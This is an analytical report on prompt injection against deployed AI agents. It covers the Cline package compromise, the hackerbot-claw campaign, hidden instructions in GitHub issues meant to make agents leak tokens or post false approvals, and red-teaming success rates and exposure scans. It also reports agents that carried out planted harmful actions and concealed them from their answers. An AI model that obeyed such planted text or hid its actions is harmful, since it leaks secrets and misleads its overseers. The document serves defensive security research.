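The unauthorised package differed from the previous version only in its version number and an added script that installed OpenClaw, a personal AI agent. Cline describes OpenClaw as legitimate software that poses no security risk, and reports no theft of user data. Still, users had not asked for a second AI agent, and the attacker could have used the same token to distribute much more harmful software.

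The package stayed up for about eight hours before Cline published a clean version. In many accounts, it reached 4,000 developers' machines, a figure also used in the title of Grith's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines*. The zarpa-cat blog reports approximately 4,000 downloads in the body of its post. The number of downloads can differ from the number of developers' machines because one machine can download a package several times and automated build systems download packages without a developer present.

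The 4,000 figure is plausible as a number of downloads. The AI Incident Database cites an estimate by Socket, a security company, that people and programs downloaded Cline's tool about 90,000 times a week. Eight hours at that rate gives 90,000 × 8 ÷ 168, or roughly 4,300. Cline's post-mortem doesn't say how many machines were affected, so the number of developers who ended up with OpenClaw is unknown and could be well below 4,000.

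### The two attacks compared

The Cline column assumes that the attacker entered through the agent.

| | Meta's support assistant | Cline's issue-sorting agent |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of entry | A chat, and a connection that seemed to come from the right area | A GitHub account and one issue |
| Steps | Three: request the link, set a new password, log in | Five: steer the agent, alter the cache, wait for the nightly run, copy the token, publish |
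| Delay before harm | Minutes | About two weeks between the suspicious nightly runs and the package |
| Who was harmed | The owners of the accounts | Developers who installed the new version; Cline |
| How people noticed | Public reports of stolen accounts, after about six weeks | Khan's checks of public run records; after publication, automatic monitoring |
| How the company undid it | Disabled the tool, cancelled the links and secured the accounts | Revoked the token and replaced the package; users had to remove OpenClaw themselves |

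Cline had more chances than Meta to stop the attack against it because that attack took more steps. Cline could have acted on Khan's first report or investigated the strange nightly failures. Even after the theft, revoking the right token would have prevented the release. At Meta, a single missing check let a stranger into somebody else's account, and the harm followed almost at once.

The monitoring company StepSecurity detected the unauthorised Cline package 14 minutes after it appeared, but Cline did not publish a replacement for nearly eight hours. It was the middle of the night in California, and early detection is of limited use when nobody who can withdraw the release is awake.

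The Instagram attackers took up to about 20,000 accounts by repeating an easy trick for weeks, although attacking a support agent yields only one account at a time. A poisoned release should in theory do far more damage, but Cline's attacker used the company's token only once, causing perhaps 4,000 downloads of a harmless program. Khan had feared a malicious update to Cline's editor extension, for which the company claimed 5 million installations, but Cline had successfully replaced the tokens needed to publish one.

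The Instagram case also weakens the assumption that a company will quickly notice thousands of locked-out customers. The published count has no daily breakdown, so most of the takeovers may have happened in the last few days. But if they were spread over the six weeks, Meta missed many complaints, perhaps partly because users could not reach a human through the normal support channels, as they told 404 Media.

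Both attacks became public because they had visible results, such as a strange post on a famous account or an unexpected program in a package. An attacker who uses a support agent to copy a few customer records, as Zenity did with its replica, leaves nothing so obvious. Known incidents show that attackers cause real harm through deployed agents, but they are probably a poor sample of all attacks. They also don't give a success rate, because neither company has published the number of failed attempts.

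### A bot that mostly attacked ordinary workflows

Four days after the Cline package appeared, a GitHub account called hackerbot-claw began attacking public repositories. Its profile described it as an autonomous security research agent running on Claude Opus 4.5. In *hackerbot-claw*, Sharma (2026) identifies seven targets between 21 February and 2 March, including projects belonging to Microsoft and DataDog. Sharma works for StepSecurity, which sells protection against such attacks. He gives two different counts of the targets where the bot ran code, at least four and at least six, so the descriptions of individual attacks are more useful than either total.

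The worst damage was to Trivy, Aqua Security's widely used vulnerability scanner. The bot opened a pull request, and a workflow using the risky pull_request_target trigger ran the pull request's code with access to the project's secrets. The bot obtained one of the project's access tokens, and nineteen minutes later someone used it to push a change directly to the repository.

Aqua Security later disclosed that the intruder had also made the repository private and deleted years of releases. A suspicious file was uploaded to a marketplace that distributes Trivy's extension for code editors. According to *Hackerbot-Claw* (Cohen, 2026), the campaign's malicious extension used developers' own AI coding tools to steal credentials.

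The bot got into Trivy without having to fool an AI agent. At Microsoft and DataDog it used script injection, hiding its commands in a branch name in one case and in file names in the other. A warning about the campaign on Openwall's security mailing list (Openwall, 2026) also mentions workflows that never checked whether the person starting them was authorised. InfoQ (2026) reports that the attacker's GitHub account was gone by the time it covered the campaign. Maintainers had known about these weaknesses for years, but an automated attacker can look for them in many projects at once.

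Only one of the seven attacks targeted an AI agent. The ambient-code project let any GitHub user start a workflow in which Claude reviewed pull requests. The bot submitted a pull request that replaced the project's CLAUDE.md, a file of instructions that Claude Code normally trusts. The new version contained instructions for the agent to alter the project's front page and post a false approval.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 identified the attack, refused to follow the instructions and warned the maintainers. It did the same when the bot sent a subtler version. The workflow also limited the agent to four commands, none of which could change a file, so the agent could not have altered the front page even if it had followed the instructions. It could still have posted the false approval, because one of the commands let it comment.

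Two refusals are encouraging but are limited evidence of how the model would respond to other wordings. An older Claude model obeyed Khan's planted instruction every time in his copy of Cline's repository, but the instructions differed as well as the models, so it's unclear how much of the improvement came from the newer model. In this campaign, the bot did its damage through ordinary workflow faults and failed to manipulate the agent.

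A still larger campaign in November 2026 also did not target agents. The attacker used stolen GitHub credentials to open test pull requests in 61,764 repositories, according to Help Net Security's *Check your GitHub repos* (2026). Malware ran in more than 1,800 repositories and sent out secrets. The malware also looked for the tokens that developers use for AI services, so attackers can target a coding agent's credentials without attacking the agent itself.

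The attacker reversed each change within a minute and deleted the record of the run. Often the only trace was a missing number in the list of runs. Khan found the suspicious failures at Cline because the logs were still there, and he would have found much less if the attacker had deleted them in the same way.

### Hidden instructions in public repositories

Searching for the text that attackers leave behind can reveal attacks that never became news. In *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, Nakibly and Babo (2026) searched about 142.7 million GitHub issues, pull requests and comments for text that GitHub hides from human readers but that an agent receives in full. After automatic filtering and a manual review, they found 43 attacks on other people's agents, or about one in 3.3 million items.

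The rate of one in 3.3 million understates the risk to well-known projects, because most of those items were in projects where no agent with useful access would read them. Of the 43 attacks, 19 targeted repositories belonging to Microsoft, Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, GitHub or Elastic. Google's Gemini CLI repository, where Aikido had found its main example of PromptPwnd, received four between March and August 2026. A well-known project with a public issue-sorting agent can more realistically expect an attempt every month or two.

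In nine cases the hidden text used the names of the agent's actual tools or output fields, which the attacker must have taken from the project's workflow files. One issue in the Gemini CLI repository looked like an ordinary bug report about start-up crashes, but it contained hidden instructions for the agent that looks for duplicate issues to put the repository token where a later step might reveal it.

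The most common goal was stealing secrets, in 19 of the 43. Another 16 tried to make an agent do something else for the attacker, but 11 of these came from one account that planted the same bait in its own repositories. The other eight tried to change an agent's verdict, for example by telling a sorting agent that someone had already reviewed and approved the issue.

One case combines both kinds of agent. The owner of a small game on Discord, a chat service, lets players request features, which a bot turns into GitHub issues for a coding agent to implement. One player hid an instruction in a request, telling the agent to make the new command also award that player a million points and to keep this secret. The bot let a customer write a specification for the coding agent without a GitHub account.

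The search counts attempts, and it misses some important ones. Nakibly and Babo counted only hidden text, so an attack in a visible issue title, like the one Khan tested on his copy of Cline, would not appear. Their data for the months before June 2026 is also incomplete. But some of the 43 may be researchers' work, since six sent data to services that security testers often use. The accounts behind the attacks had a median age of 2.8 years, which suggests that few were created for the purpose.

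Nakibly and Babo separately excluded 30 hidden texts intended for workflows that paste issue text into a shell command. These attacks use the same public issues as a prompt injection and can reach the same secrets, but they don't involve a language model. A project that counted only the 43 would underestimate how many strangers were trying to get into pipelines through issues.

When Nakibly and Babo checked again on 10 November 2026, 34 of the 43 attacks were still online and unchanged. Some maintainers may have seen the text and left it because the attack had failed. But GitHub doesn't display the text on the page, so others may never have known about the attack.

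## Controlled experiments on how often attacks succeed

The attacks on Meta and Cline provide no success rate, but researchers can calculate one in an experiment because they know how many attacks they sent. Some have attacked the same models in several kinds of work, which helps to show whether a model is easier to subvert when it handles messages or when it works on code. So far, the answer differs from model to model. Attackers who adapt their methods can raise the success rate far more than a change of setting usually does.

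### A user task and a planted instruction

These experiments usually follow the design of AgentDojo, a test framework that researchers at ETH Zurich published in 2024. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, a January 2025 article from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), explains how it works. The tester gives the agent a legitimate task that involves reading material such as emails or files, and plants an instruction in that material to do something harmful. The attack succeeds if the agent carries out the harmful instruction. AgentDojo simulates the tools the agent would use in an office, a travel service, a bank and the chat program Slack.

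AgentDojo also scores whether the agent finished its legitimate task. Without that score, an agent that refused to open any email would look perfectly secure. The framework has 97 tasks and 629 attack cases, according to *AgentDojo wins the Center for AI Safety SafeBench competition* (pratikdhanave, 2025).

Published attack success rates are hard to compare because some measure the share of attempts that succeeded and others measure the share of tasks on which an attacker eventually succeeded.

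### Three settings in one competition

The most direct comparison of settings comes from a public competition that Gray Swan, an AI security company, ran with several AI developers and the US and UK governments' AI institutes. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) report in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. Participants could see an agent's response and revise their attack as often as they liked. The models had random names so that nobody could target one company's product.

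| Setting | Scenarios | The agent's work | Where the attacker's text appeared | Attempts that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool use | 18 | Calling functions for shopping, healthcare, finance, smart homes and software development | Fields such as messages and reviews | 4.82% |
| Computer use | 8 | Operating a screen with mouse and keyboard | Sidebars, adverts and similar places | 3.13% |
| Coding | 15 | Running commands and editing files in a repository | Code comments, configuration files, descriptions of pull requests | 2.51% |

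The success rates exclude four pilot scenarios. Tool use is the closest match to the support agent, and coding is the closest match to the pipeline agent, so on a plain reading the support agent is about twice as easy to subvert as the pipeline agent.

Dziemian and colleagues suggest that the gap between the coding and tool-use scenarios may partly reflect how realistic each test was. They built the coding scenarios from transcripts of real coding sessions, which may resemble the models' safety training data, whereas a language model generated some of the results in the tool-use scenarios.

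The gap also varies between models. The paper names Claude Opus 4.5 as the only model for which tool use was not the weakest setting, but by its own figures Gemini 2.5 Pro was another exception, at 16.2% on computer use and 8.9% on tool use. The choice of model made a much bigger difference than the setting, with overall rates ranging from 0.5% for Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* suggests that buyers could use such comparisons when choosing a model. Anthropic proposed the competition and its models did best, but the random names make favouritism by the attackers unlikely.

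These rates also depend heavily on what is counted. Participants could try an attack privately before submitting it for judging, and the 8,648 successes were 3.2% of all attempts but 12.8% of submissions. In most scenarios, an attack counted as a success only if the agent took the harmful action and did not mention it in its final answer. The published figures imply that about 2% of attempts on Opus 4.5 led to the harmful action, and that the model concealed only a quarter of these actions. Concealment matters when a person reads the agent's answer, so the 2% figure is more relevant for a support agent that runs unattended overnight.

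### The order changes with the model

The system card (safety report) that Anthropic released with Claude Sonnet 5 includes a smaller comparison. In a one-week bug bounty, again with Gray Swan, expert attackers tried 11 new scenarios on models whose names they didn't know. The Claude models ran without the extra protections in Anthropic's products.

| Model | Tool use | Coding | Computer use |
|---|---|---|---|
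| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.83% | 3.3% | 0.45% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 0.41% | 0.07% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.35% | 0.1% | 0.07% |

Attacks on Sonnet 4.6 succeeded most often in coding, four times as often as in tool use. Attacks on its successor, Sonnet 5, succeeded most often in tool use. If a company had moved its most sensitive work from a pipeline agent to a support agent because of the first result, upgrading to Sonnet 5 would have left that work with the more vulnerable agent.

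Each setting had only three or four scenarios, so one scenario that happened to suit a clever attack could have changed the order. That is less likely to explain the large drop in coding, from 3.3% to 0.1%, and other tests of the two models found a similar improvement.

Anthropic's later system card for Claude Opus 5 also splits its results by setting, this time using Shade, an automated attacker from Gray Swan that learns from its failures. With extended thinking on (the model reasons at length before it acts), the success rate per attempt was nearly the same in coding (0.56%) and computer use (0.54%). Claude Mythos 5, also covered in the card, had rates of 0.45% in coding, 0.82% in computer use and 29.7% when browsing the web.

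The gap is large, but those tests differ in more than setting. For coding, Anthropic tuned Shade on earlier models and then used it against the new ones. For computer use, Shade could improve directly against the test cases. The browsing test used attacks by professional human attackers, in environments chosen so that the agent always saw the attack. VentureBeat reported a similar contrast for Claude Opus 4.6, with no successes in 200 coding attempts and a 17.8% success rate for a single attempt through a graphical interface. The article describes this as the same attack moved to a different system, but Anthropic's later cards describe separate scenarios for each.

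### Different software around the same model

How often attacks succeed can depend as much on the agent's harness as on the kind of work it does. *Beyond the Payload* (2026) reports tests of GPT-5.4 running in two coding agents, with an attacker's text planted in a software project's files. When a user asked the agent to set up the project, the attack succeeded in 31.0% of runs in OpenAI's Codex and 17.1% in OpenCode. In another task, with the planted text in a test file, the rates were 51.3% and 11.8%. Each figure comes from only about 40 runs, but the gap in the second task is too wide to attribute to chance.

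The user's phrasing also affected how often attacks succeeded. For the set-up task in Codex, the rate ranged from 17.5% for a short, indirect request to 37.5% for a vague one with typing errors. The owner of a pipeline agent writes the request once, in the workflow file, and can test that wording in advance. A support agent also has fixed instructions, but each customer phrases the task differently.

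In the same experiment, the attack succeeded against Claude Code, running Sonnet 4.6, in 5.6% of set-up runs, and the agent raised an alert in 38.9%. An alert is useful to a programmer watching the screen, but in an unattended pipeline it may end up in a log that nobody opens.

Older coding tests found much higher success rates. *Your AI, My Shell* (2025) reports rates of 66.9% to 84.1% for 314 prepared attacks on Cursor, an AI code editor, across five kinds of project. The competition's 2.51% for coding doesn't contradict this. Nakibly and Babo's summary of this research describes attacks through templates and through rule files, which coding agents tend to trust. The competition also counted every failed attempt by hundreds of participants of mixed skill, while the Cursor test used finished attacks against older models.

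### Fixed attacks and adaptive attackers

A fixed list of attacks becomes less informative once developers have trained their models to resist it. For example, when CAISI tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet (released in October 2024), the strongest attack already in AgentDojo succeeded 11% of the time. CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) then developed new attacks on some of the simulated office tasks and tested them on others they had set aside. The best new attack succeeded 81% of the time. The new attacks also worked in the travel, chat and banking simulations, although they weren't designed for those.

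In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 published defences. Their attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them, although the majority had originally reported attack success rates near zero. One defence marks the text that the model should trust, and another repeats the user's request after the outside text. AgentDojo's fixed attacks succeeded against these two as little as 1% of the time, but an automated search for better wording raised the rate to over 95% for both.

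Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers a lot of computing power because they wanted to know whether anyone could break each defence, not how much computing power that would take. Their 90% figure therefore doesn't predict what a casual attacker would achieve, but it makes a near-zero score on fixed attacks almost worthless as evidence of safety. Heaton (2026), in *The safety number that was zero until someone tried*, gives the recent example of Anthropic's coding agent, which had a perfect score in a commissioned test before Rehberger's attack worked 60% to 80% of the time on a small sample.

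Newer models seem to hold up better against attackers who adapt. Shade's success rate in coding fell from 7.03% against Opus 4.8 to 0.56% against Opus 5. Some of that fall may be because the attacker was tuned on earlier models, since CAISI found that tuning to the new model was what raised the success rate. But in the bug bounty, people worked directly against Sonnet 5 and succeeded in only 0.1% of coding attempts, so much of the improvement is probably real.

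Anthropic's filters, which inspect whatever a tool returns before the model acts on it, reduce the rates further. They cut Opus 5's coding rate from 0.56% to 0.18%. In the browsing test, the filters and a second check on the agent's actions brought the rate from 3.70% to zero in 1,290 attempts. Given what happened to the 12 defences, these figures will be more convincing if they hold up after outsiders have had a long time to design attacks against the filters.

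An attack developed for one scenario or model often works on others. Dziemian and colleagues found 63 nearly identical attacks that between them worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. Attacks that had worked on Opus 4.5 worked on each of the other models 44% to 81% of the time. Attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL, a much weaker model, never worked on Opus 4.5. However, the most successful techniques in coding were mostly different from those in tool use. An attacker who had successfully attacked a pipeline agent would have a head start on a support agent with the same model, but would probably need to change the approach.

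OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) reports that the company's latest models have reached the ceiling of the common robustness tests, which is partly why it trained an automated attacker. Many other models are far from that ceiling. Gray Swan's Frontier Hazard Tracker, described in iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, found that attackers succeeded within 15 attacks 2.3% of the time against Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 94.3% of the time against Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. Those figures don't separate coding from other work.

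### Repeated attempts

Suppose that every attempt has the same chance *p* of succeeding and that no attempt affects another. Each one fails with probability 1 − *p*, so *k* attempts all fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*k*. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore:

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

At *p* = 1%, Claude Sonnet 4.5's overall rate in the competition, 100 attempts give an attacker about a 63% chance of at least one success. At 0.1%, Sonnet 5's coding rate in the bug bounty, the chance is about 10%, and reaching 63% takes about 1,000 attempts. Only hostile messages count towards *k*, not the ordinary emails a support agent reads each day.

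Some tests have measured repeated attempts directly, so we can check the formula against them. The figures for Opus 4.5 come from a Gray Swan benchmark, reported in The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. The other two come from CAISI and Anthropic.

| Model | One attempt | Number of attempts | Formula | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 57% | 25 | almost 100% | 80% |
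| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 15 | 38% | 20.0% |

The formula overestimates every time, mainly because *p* is an average over tasks, some easy to attack and some nearly impossible. If each attempt has a 2% chance of success on half the tasks and no chance on the other half, *p* is 1%. After 100 attempts on each task, the attacker will have broken about 87% of the first half and none of the second. That is about 43% of all tasks, compared with the 63% that the formula predicts.

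Shade made 200 attempts against Opus 5 on each scenario, and the success rate per attempt was almost equal in coding and computer use. At those rates, the formula predicts that Shade would break about two-thirds of the scenarios in either setting. It actually broke 13 of 40 in coding and 1 of 14 in computer use, so all its computer-use successes came from one scenario. An agent's owner therefore needs to know whether their own set-up resembles the weak scenario, which they can't learn from an average.

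Participants in the competition could also reuse an attack that worked, which may explain why the count of successes against several models rose sharply at certain points. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on the Claude and GPT models where they had first succeeded, at least half worked again. After a first success, an attacker's chance of succeeding on the next attempt may therefore be closer to 50% than to 1%.

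### An inbox and an issue tracker

Anthropic points out that its tests make attacks easier than they would be in practice, because real attackers usually don't know how their target works and each further attempt increases the risk that someone will notice. Each of the two example agents lacks one of these protections.

The pipeline agent's design is public, so an attacker can practise on a private copy and post only the attempt that worked. But public attempts carry an account name, and maintainers can block the account or delete the issue. Even hidden text stays in the page's source, which let Nakibly and Babo count attacks on GitHub. They also cite a similar search of 1.2 billion web addresses, which found about 15,300 injections.

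Outsiders cannot make such a count for a private inbox. The support agent's design is harder to discover, although Zenity's researchers learned about their replica's set-up by asking it. An attacker can send hundreds of variations from different addresses and use the agent's replies to see which ones came close to working. Most failed attempts will look like odd customer emails, and a company that has automated its inbox may have nobody reading them.

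The number of attempts can outweigh the difference between settings. Suppose an attacker can send 500 emails but risks opening only five public issues. With Sonnet 5's rates from the bug bounty, the formula gives an 83% chance of success for the inbox (0.35% per attempt) and 0.5% for the issue tracker (0.1% per attempt). With 500 attempts on each, the chances are 83% and 39%. The attempt counts are invented, and the formula overstates all of these chances. But an owner can do more about the number of attempts (*k*) than about the success rate per attempt (*p*), by limiting how often one sender can start the agent and by reviewing failed attempts.

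### Customers who argue

In most injection tests, the user is honest and a third party plants the hostile text. Support agents also have to deal with customers who want something they aren't entitled to. *Effective Red-Teaming of Policy-Adherent Agents* (2025) describes CRAFT, a group of cooperating models that plays such a customer. CRAFT picks out the relevant parts of the company's policy, plans how to get around them, and adjusts to each reply during the conversation. The simulated customer wants only a personal benefit, such as a refund the policy rules out, and isn't trying to disrupt the agent.

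This tests a kind of failure that AgentDojo's design leaves out, in which the agent accepts a bad argument rather than following a planted instruction. It is the nearest experiment to the polite impostor, although CRAFT's customer mostly exploits the details of the rules rather than lying about who they are. In a pipeline, the closest equivalent is a contributor who talks a reviewing agent into approving a bad change.

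According to *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), participants in a competition in March and April 2025 could attack agents in 44 simulated deployments by arguing with them in a chat or planting instructions in their data. UK AISI reports 1.8 million attempts and more than 60,000 successes, or about 3.3%. Nearly all the agents broke most of their rules within 10 to 100 attempts. The totals combine both kinds of attack, so they don't show which works better.

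### From a hijacked model to real harm

A success rate measures how often the model does what the attacker wanted, not what the attacker gains. CAISI makes this point with its 57% average, which covers five tasks of very different severity. The mildest was sending a harmless email to a stranger. In the worst, the agent had to send away the user's five largest files, delete the originals and email a ransom demand.

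For the two example agents, the damage to expect from an attack campaign depends on four quantities:

expected damage = attempts × success rate × chance that the later steps work × damage per success

An attacker who hijacks the support agent has almost nothing left to do, whereas one who hijacks the pipeline agent must still get through the cache and the release workflow. More of the pipeline hijackings will therefore fail at a later step, but those that succeed can reach many more people. The twofold gap between tool use and coding in the competition is small compared with the difference between one customer's account and the roughly 4,000 downloads of the unauthorised Cline package.

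Experiments provide little evidence about the last two quantities. In the competition's coding scenarios, the judging software checked whether the agent had run a particular command or changed a particular file. These were simulations, so no stolen credential gave access to anything and no altered release reached a user. Some tests also use a replica instead of the real agent. *QueryIPI* (2025) rebuilt five coding products, including Cursor and Cline, from their internal prompts because the real ones were awkward to automate, then checked the attacks on actual products as well.

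Dziemian and colleagues call their rates an upper bound on what an attacker could achieve in a single turn, since participants saw the whole conversation and knew the exact action to aim for. The researchers had also asked vendors to switch off filters. The bound is reasonable for a single turn, but someone attacking a support agent can write back as many times as they like, which the contest did not allow.

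Newer contests are moving closer to deployed products. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists six rounds of the Gray Swan competition between late 2025 and August 2026, and describes a separate three-week bounty for attacks on agents' production harnesses. Testing production harnesses should give better estimates of how often attacks succeed against the whole product. The later steps of an attack will still depend on which records, tokens and workflows each company has connected to the agent.

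## Scans and surveys of how many deployed agents are exposed

Several groups have tried to count the owners who have connected too much to their agents, with totals ranging from five companies to more than 3,000 agents. The totals aren't directly comparable because each group searched in a different place and defined exposure differently.

### Three totals without a denominator

The best-known figure for support agents comes from Zenity, which had attacked a replica of one. At Black Hat in 2025, the company said it had found more than 3,000 vulnerable Copilot Studio agents online. Journalists repeated the total without reporting how many agents Zenity had examined or how it decided which were vulnerable. People also build other kinds of agent with Copilot Studio, so some of the 3,000 may never deal with the public.

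Zenity demonstrated the theft of a customer database only on its own replica, although at least one news report said these agents had leaked theirs. Microsoft told reporters that the attack no longer worked. If so, a single patch may have protected most of the 3,000 agents from it without changing their access to data. The number of exposed agents could now be near zero or still in the thousands, depending on whether "exposed" means open to a working attack or having a dangerous combination of access.

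For pipeline agents, Daelman reports that PromptPwnd affected at least five Fortune 500 companies. A workflow was at risk if it put outsiders' text into an agent's prompt and gave the agent both powerful credentials and tools that could run commands or publish text. Daelman doesn't say how many of the 500 companies Aikido checked, so the share affected could be higher than 1%. Novee counted over 100 public repositories with configurations similar to those it attacked, but some of them may have safeguards that stop the attack.

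All three companies are in the security business, and Daelman's article recommends Aikido's own scanner as a remedy. Their totals may still be accurate, but a company selling protection has little reason to be strict about what it counts as exposed.

### What public workflow files show

Academic researchers have produced better denominators for exposure rates by searching GitHub for workflows that call an AI action, a packaged step that any project can add. *GitInject* (Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues, 2026) reports that a September 2026 search returned about 30,300 workflow files that mention Claude Code's action, 2,200 for Codex and 1,600 for Gemini CLI. These figures measure use rather than exposure, because they include workflows that only trusted colleagues can start.

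*GHAgentCI* (2026), a dataset of coding agents in GitHub workflows, covers the safeguards in 9,265 workflows. Where an issue or comment starts the agent, 85% of workflows restrict who can start it, but only 19% declare the repository token's permissions. The other 81% get the repository's default permissions, which may be narrow or broad. Another 327 workflows use pull_request_target, the trigger that can give secrets to a run started by an outsider's pull request. Only 55% of these restrict who can start them, leaving about 147 that don't.

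Scheduled and manually started workflows show the opposite pattern, with more declared permissions and fewer limits on who may start them. Having fewer limits is reasonable because a stranger can't start a scheduled run. But a scheduled agent may still read issues written by strangers, so it can be open to injection without appearing in a count of unrestricted triggers.

In the most detailed measurement, *Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions*, Wang, Hou and colleagues (2026) traced text from outsiders through each workflow. They started with 1,035 AI-related actions, nearly all from GitHub's public marketplace. They then searched non-fork repositories for workflows that used these actions and collected 13,392 workflows from 10,792 repositories.

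In 881 of the collected workflows, text that an outsider could write reached a model and could then influence the agent's tools or a later script. Of these, 362 had an effective limit on who could start the run. The researchers reviewed the other 519 by hand and judged 496 exploitable, or 3.7% of all the workflows collected.

The share varies enormously between actions. The percentages below divide the exploitable cases by the number of workflows that use each action.

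| Action | Workflows using it | Judged exploitable | Share | Built-in limit on who may start it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 5,212 | 13 | 0.2% | Yes |
| Codex | 492 | 14 | 2.8% | Yes |
| Claude Code, base version | 227 | 20 | 8.8% | No |
| Gemini CLI | 244 | 31 | 12.7% | No |
| GitHub AI Inference | 795 | 393 | 49.4% | No |

The two actions with a built-in limit have the lowest shares. This is partly because Wang and colleagues treat a workflow as safe if it has an effective limit. Such a limit can be faulty, as RyotaK showed when Claude Code's check let every GitHub App through. Only 56 of the 881 workflows had an effective check written by the project, while 335 had one supplied with the action.

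Only 21 (2%) of the 1,033 actions that the researchers could analyse offer any such limit. However, those 21 include Claude Code and Codex, which together appear in about 5,700 (43%) of the 13,392 workflows.

GitHub AI Inference, which accounts for 393 of the 496 cases, isn't an agent in Willison's sense. It normally sends text to a model and returns the answer, without letting the model run tools in a loop. The danger comes from a later script that uses the answer without checking it. Without these cases, 103 remain, or about 0.8% of the workflows studied. Quoting 496 as the number of exposed pipeline agents therefore overstates the study's finding almost fivefold.

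Many of the workflows were flagged because of code copied from a template. GitHub's starter templates included a workflow that inserted the model's answer into a shell command. GitHub corrected the template in late February 2026, but 93 of the 519 flagged workflows still used the old version. Each project has to update its own copy.

### From a risky file to a working attack

Wang and colleagues call a workflow exploitable when a reviewer finds a complete path that an outsider could use. They did not attack the 496 projects. Of the cases, 343 were new, and the researchers prioritised 187 whose repositories had at least one star (a user's bookmark) or one successful workflow run. The other 156 apparently had neither, and an attacker gains little from a workflow that never runs. Maintainers answered 26 of the reports and accepted or fixed 24 cases. These replies support the method, but maintainers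 who recognised a problem were probably more likely to reply.

OpenAI's Codex repository, at the other extreme, is also on the list. Worty and Madder used a flaw in its issue-labelling workflow to begin an attack that gave them control over publishing an npm package. That workflow counts the same in the total of 496 as one in a repository that nobody uses.

Running a workflow can reveal obstacles to an attack that are easy to miss when reading its file. Isbarov and colleagues tried 69 attack routes in temporary GitHub repositories, and 14 worked. They deliberately included routes they expected the surrounding software to block, so these results don't estimate the success rate elsewhere. They had to switch Gemini's workflow to the riskier trigger to test it with outsiders' pull requests, because the original setting withheld the repository's secrets. A scanner that looked only for Gemini and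 outsiders' text would have flagged the original workflow too.

Scans can also miss exposure. Wang and colleagues trace text that a workflow copies into the prompt, and they recommend giving the agent only an issue's number and letting it fetch the issue with limited commands. But Daelman found that a Claude Code workflow open to everyone could leak a privileged token even when Claude fetched the text itself. A tool that traces only text copied into prompts would probably miss that workflow.

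Searching for actions by name is also becoming less effective. *GHAgentCI* reports that the share of newly detected agentic workflows using a vendor's dedicated action fell from 73.9% in the second quarter of 2025 to 42.1% in the third quarter of 2026. Others call the agent from the command line or use GitHub Agentic Workflows. The collection behind the 496 includes few or none of these, so the same search could miss growth in the number of exposed workflows.

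The choice of scanner can change the total severalfold. When Wang and colleagues ran Aikido's public rules on their 13,392 workflows, the rules raised 1,658 alerts but covered only 73 of the 496 cases. Aikido's rules mainly check for outsiders' text in prompts and do not follow a model's answer into a later script, so they inevitably missed most of the AI Inference cases.

Most of the extra alerts were false alarms by the researchers' standard. They checked 400 alerts that came only from Aikido's rules or three other tools, and judged 13 genuine. If Aikido's alerts resemble that sample, about 50 of its remaining 1,600 or so are genuine, and roughly one alert in 13 is exploitable overall. The researchers were comparing rivals with their own tool, so outsiders should repeat the check. Even so, counting every raw alert as a vulnerable workflow would probably exaggerate the total a great deal.

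Counts of hidden instructions to AI can greatly overstate the number of attacks. *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* reports 2,281 confirmed pieces of hidden text addressed to AI in GitHub issues, pull requests and comments, but only 43 were attacks on other people's agents. Many of the others came from projects coordinating their own agents or restricting what outside agents could do.

### The claim about 98 of 100 agents

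*AI Risk Quadrant for Agent Security* (Neelou, Malenkovich and Polyakov, 2026) reports that 98 of 100 commercial and publicly available agents combine access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to act. This widely quoted figure covers both customer-service and coding agents. According to Help Net Security's *Only 11% of production agents pass the AI agent security bar* (2026), it means that a single hostile document could take over nearly all of the 100 agents.

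Neelou and colleagues chose 100 prominent agents in ten classes, such as coding agents and browser agents, to cover the market rather than sampling at random. The 98% is therefore a share of selected products, each counted equally regardless of how many users it has. It does not measure the share of companies' deployed agents that are exposed.

Adversa AI based the scores on public evidence, such as vendors' documentation and published flaws, and on each product's documented default settings. Its scoring rules define the three conditions as reading content from outsiders, reading private data, and having any default way to send data out. In the main report, however, the third condition is the ability to execute tools. These are different tests, because an agent might run a tool that can't send anything outside.

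The report also seems to contradict itself. It says that some safer agents, including contained customer chatbots, score well because they lack one of the three conditions. But it also says that every agent in eight of the ten classes has all three, and customer chatbots belong to one of those eight classes.

The 98% figure, even if correct, counts products with a risky combination of features. Nobody tested whether a hostile document would take over each product, but Adversa AI nevertheless says that 98% "ship critically vulnerable out of the box". Adversa AI is a security company with an interest in the result, and all three lead authors list it among their affiliations, although the report calls its team independent and credits contributors from organisations including NIST, the US standards agency.

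Coding agents are among the two worst classes for both exposure to attack and strength of defences. Business process agents, which include systems that handle support tickets, are among the two best defended. Agents that talk to customers live are in a separate class, where a successful injection usually compromises one customer's record or makes one change to a connected system. This fits the difference in reach between a customer-service agent with email access and a coding agent with CI/CD access, though the classes also include products that resemble neither.

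### What outsiders can see

The scoring method penalizes products with published flaws, so well-studied products tend to look worse. Neelou and colleagues warn that an agent with many known flaws may simply have received more attention. Much of that attention goes to pipeline agents because they are easier to study.

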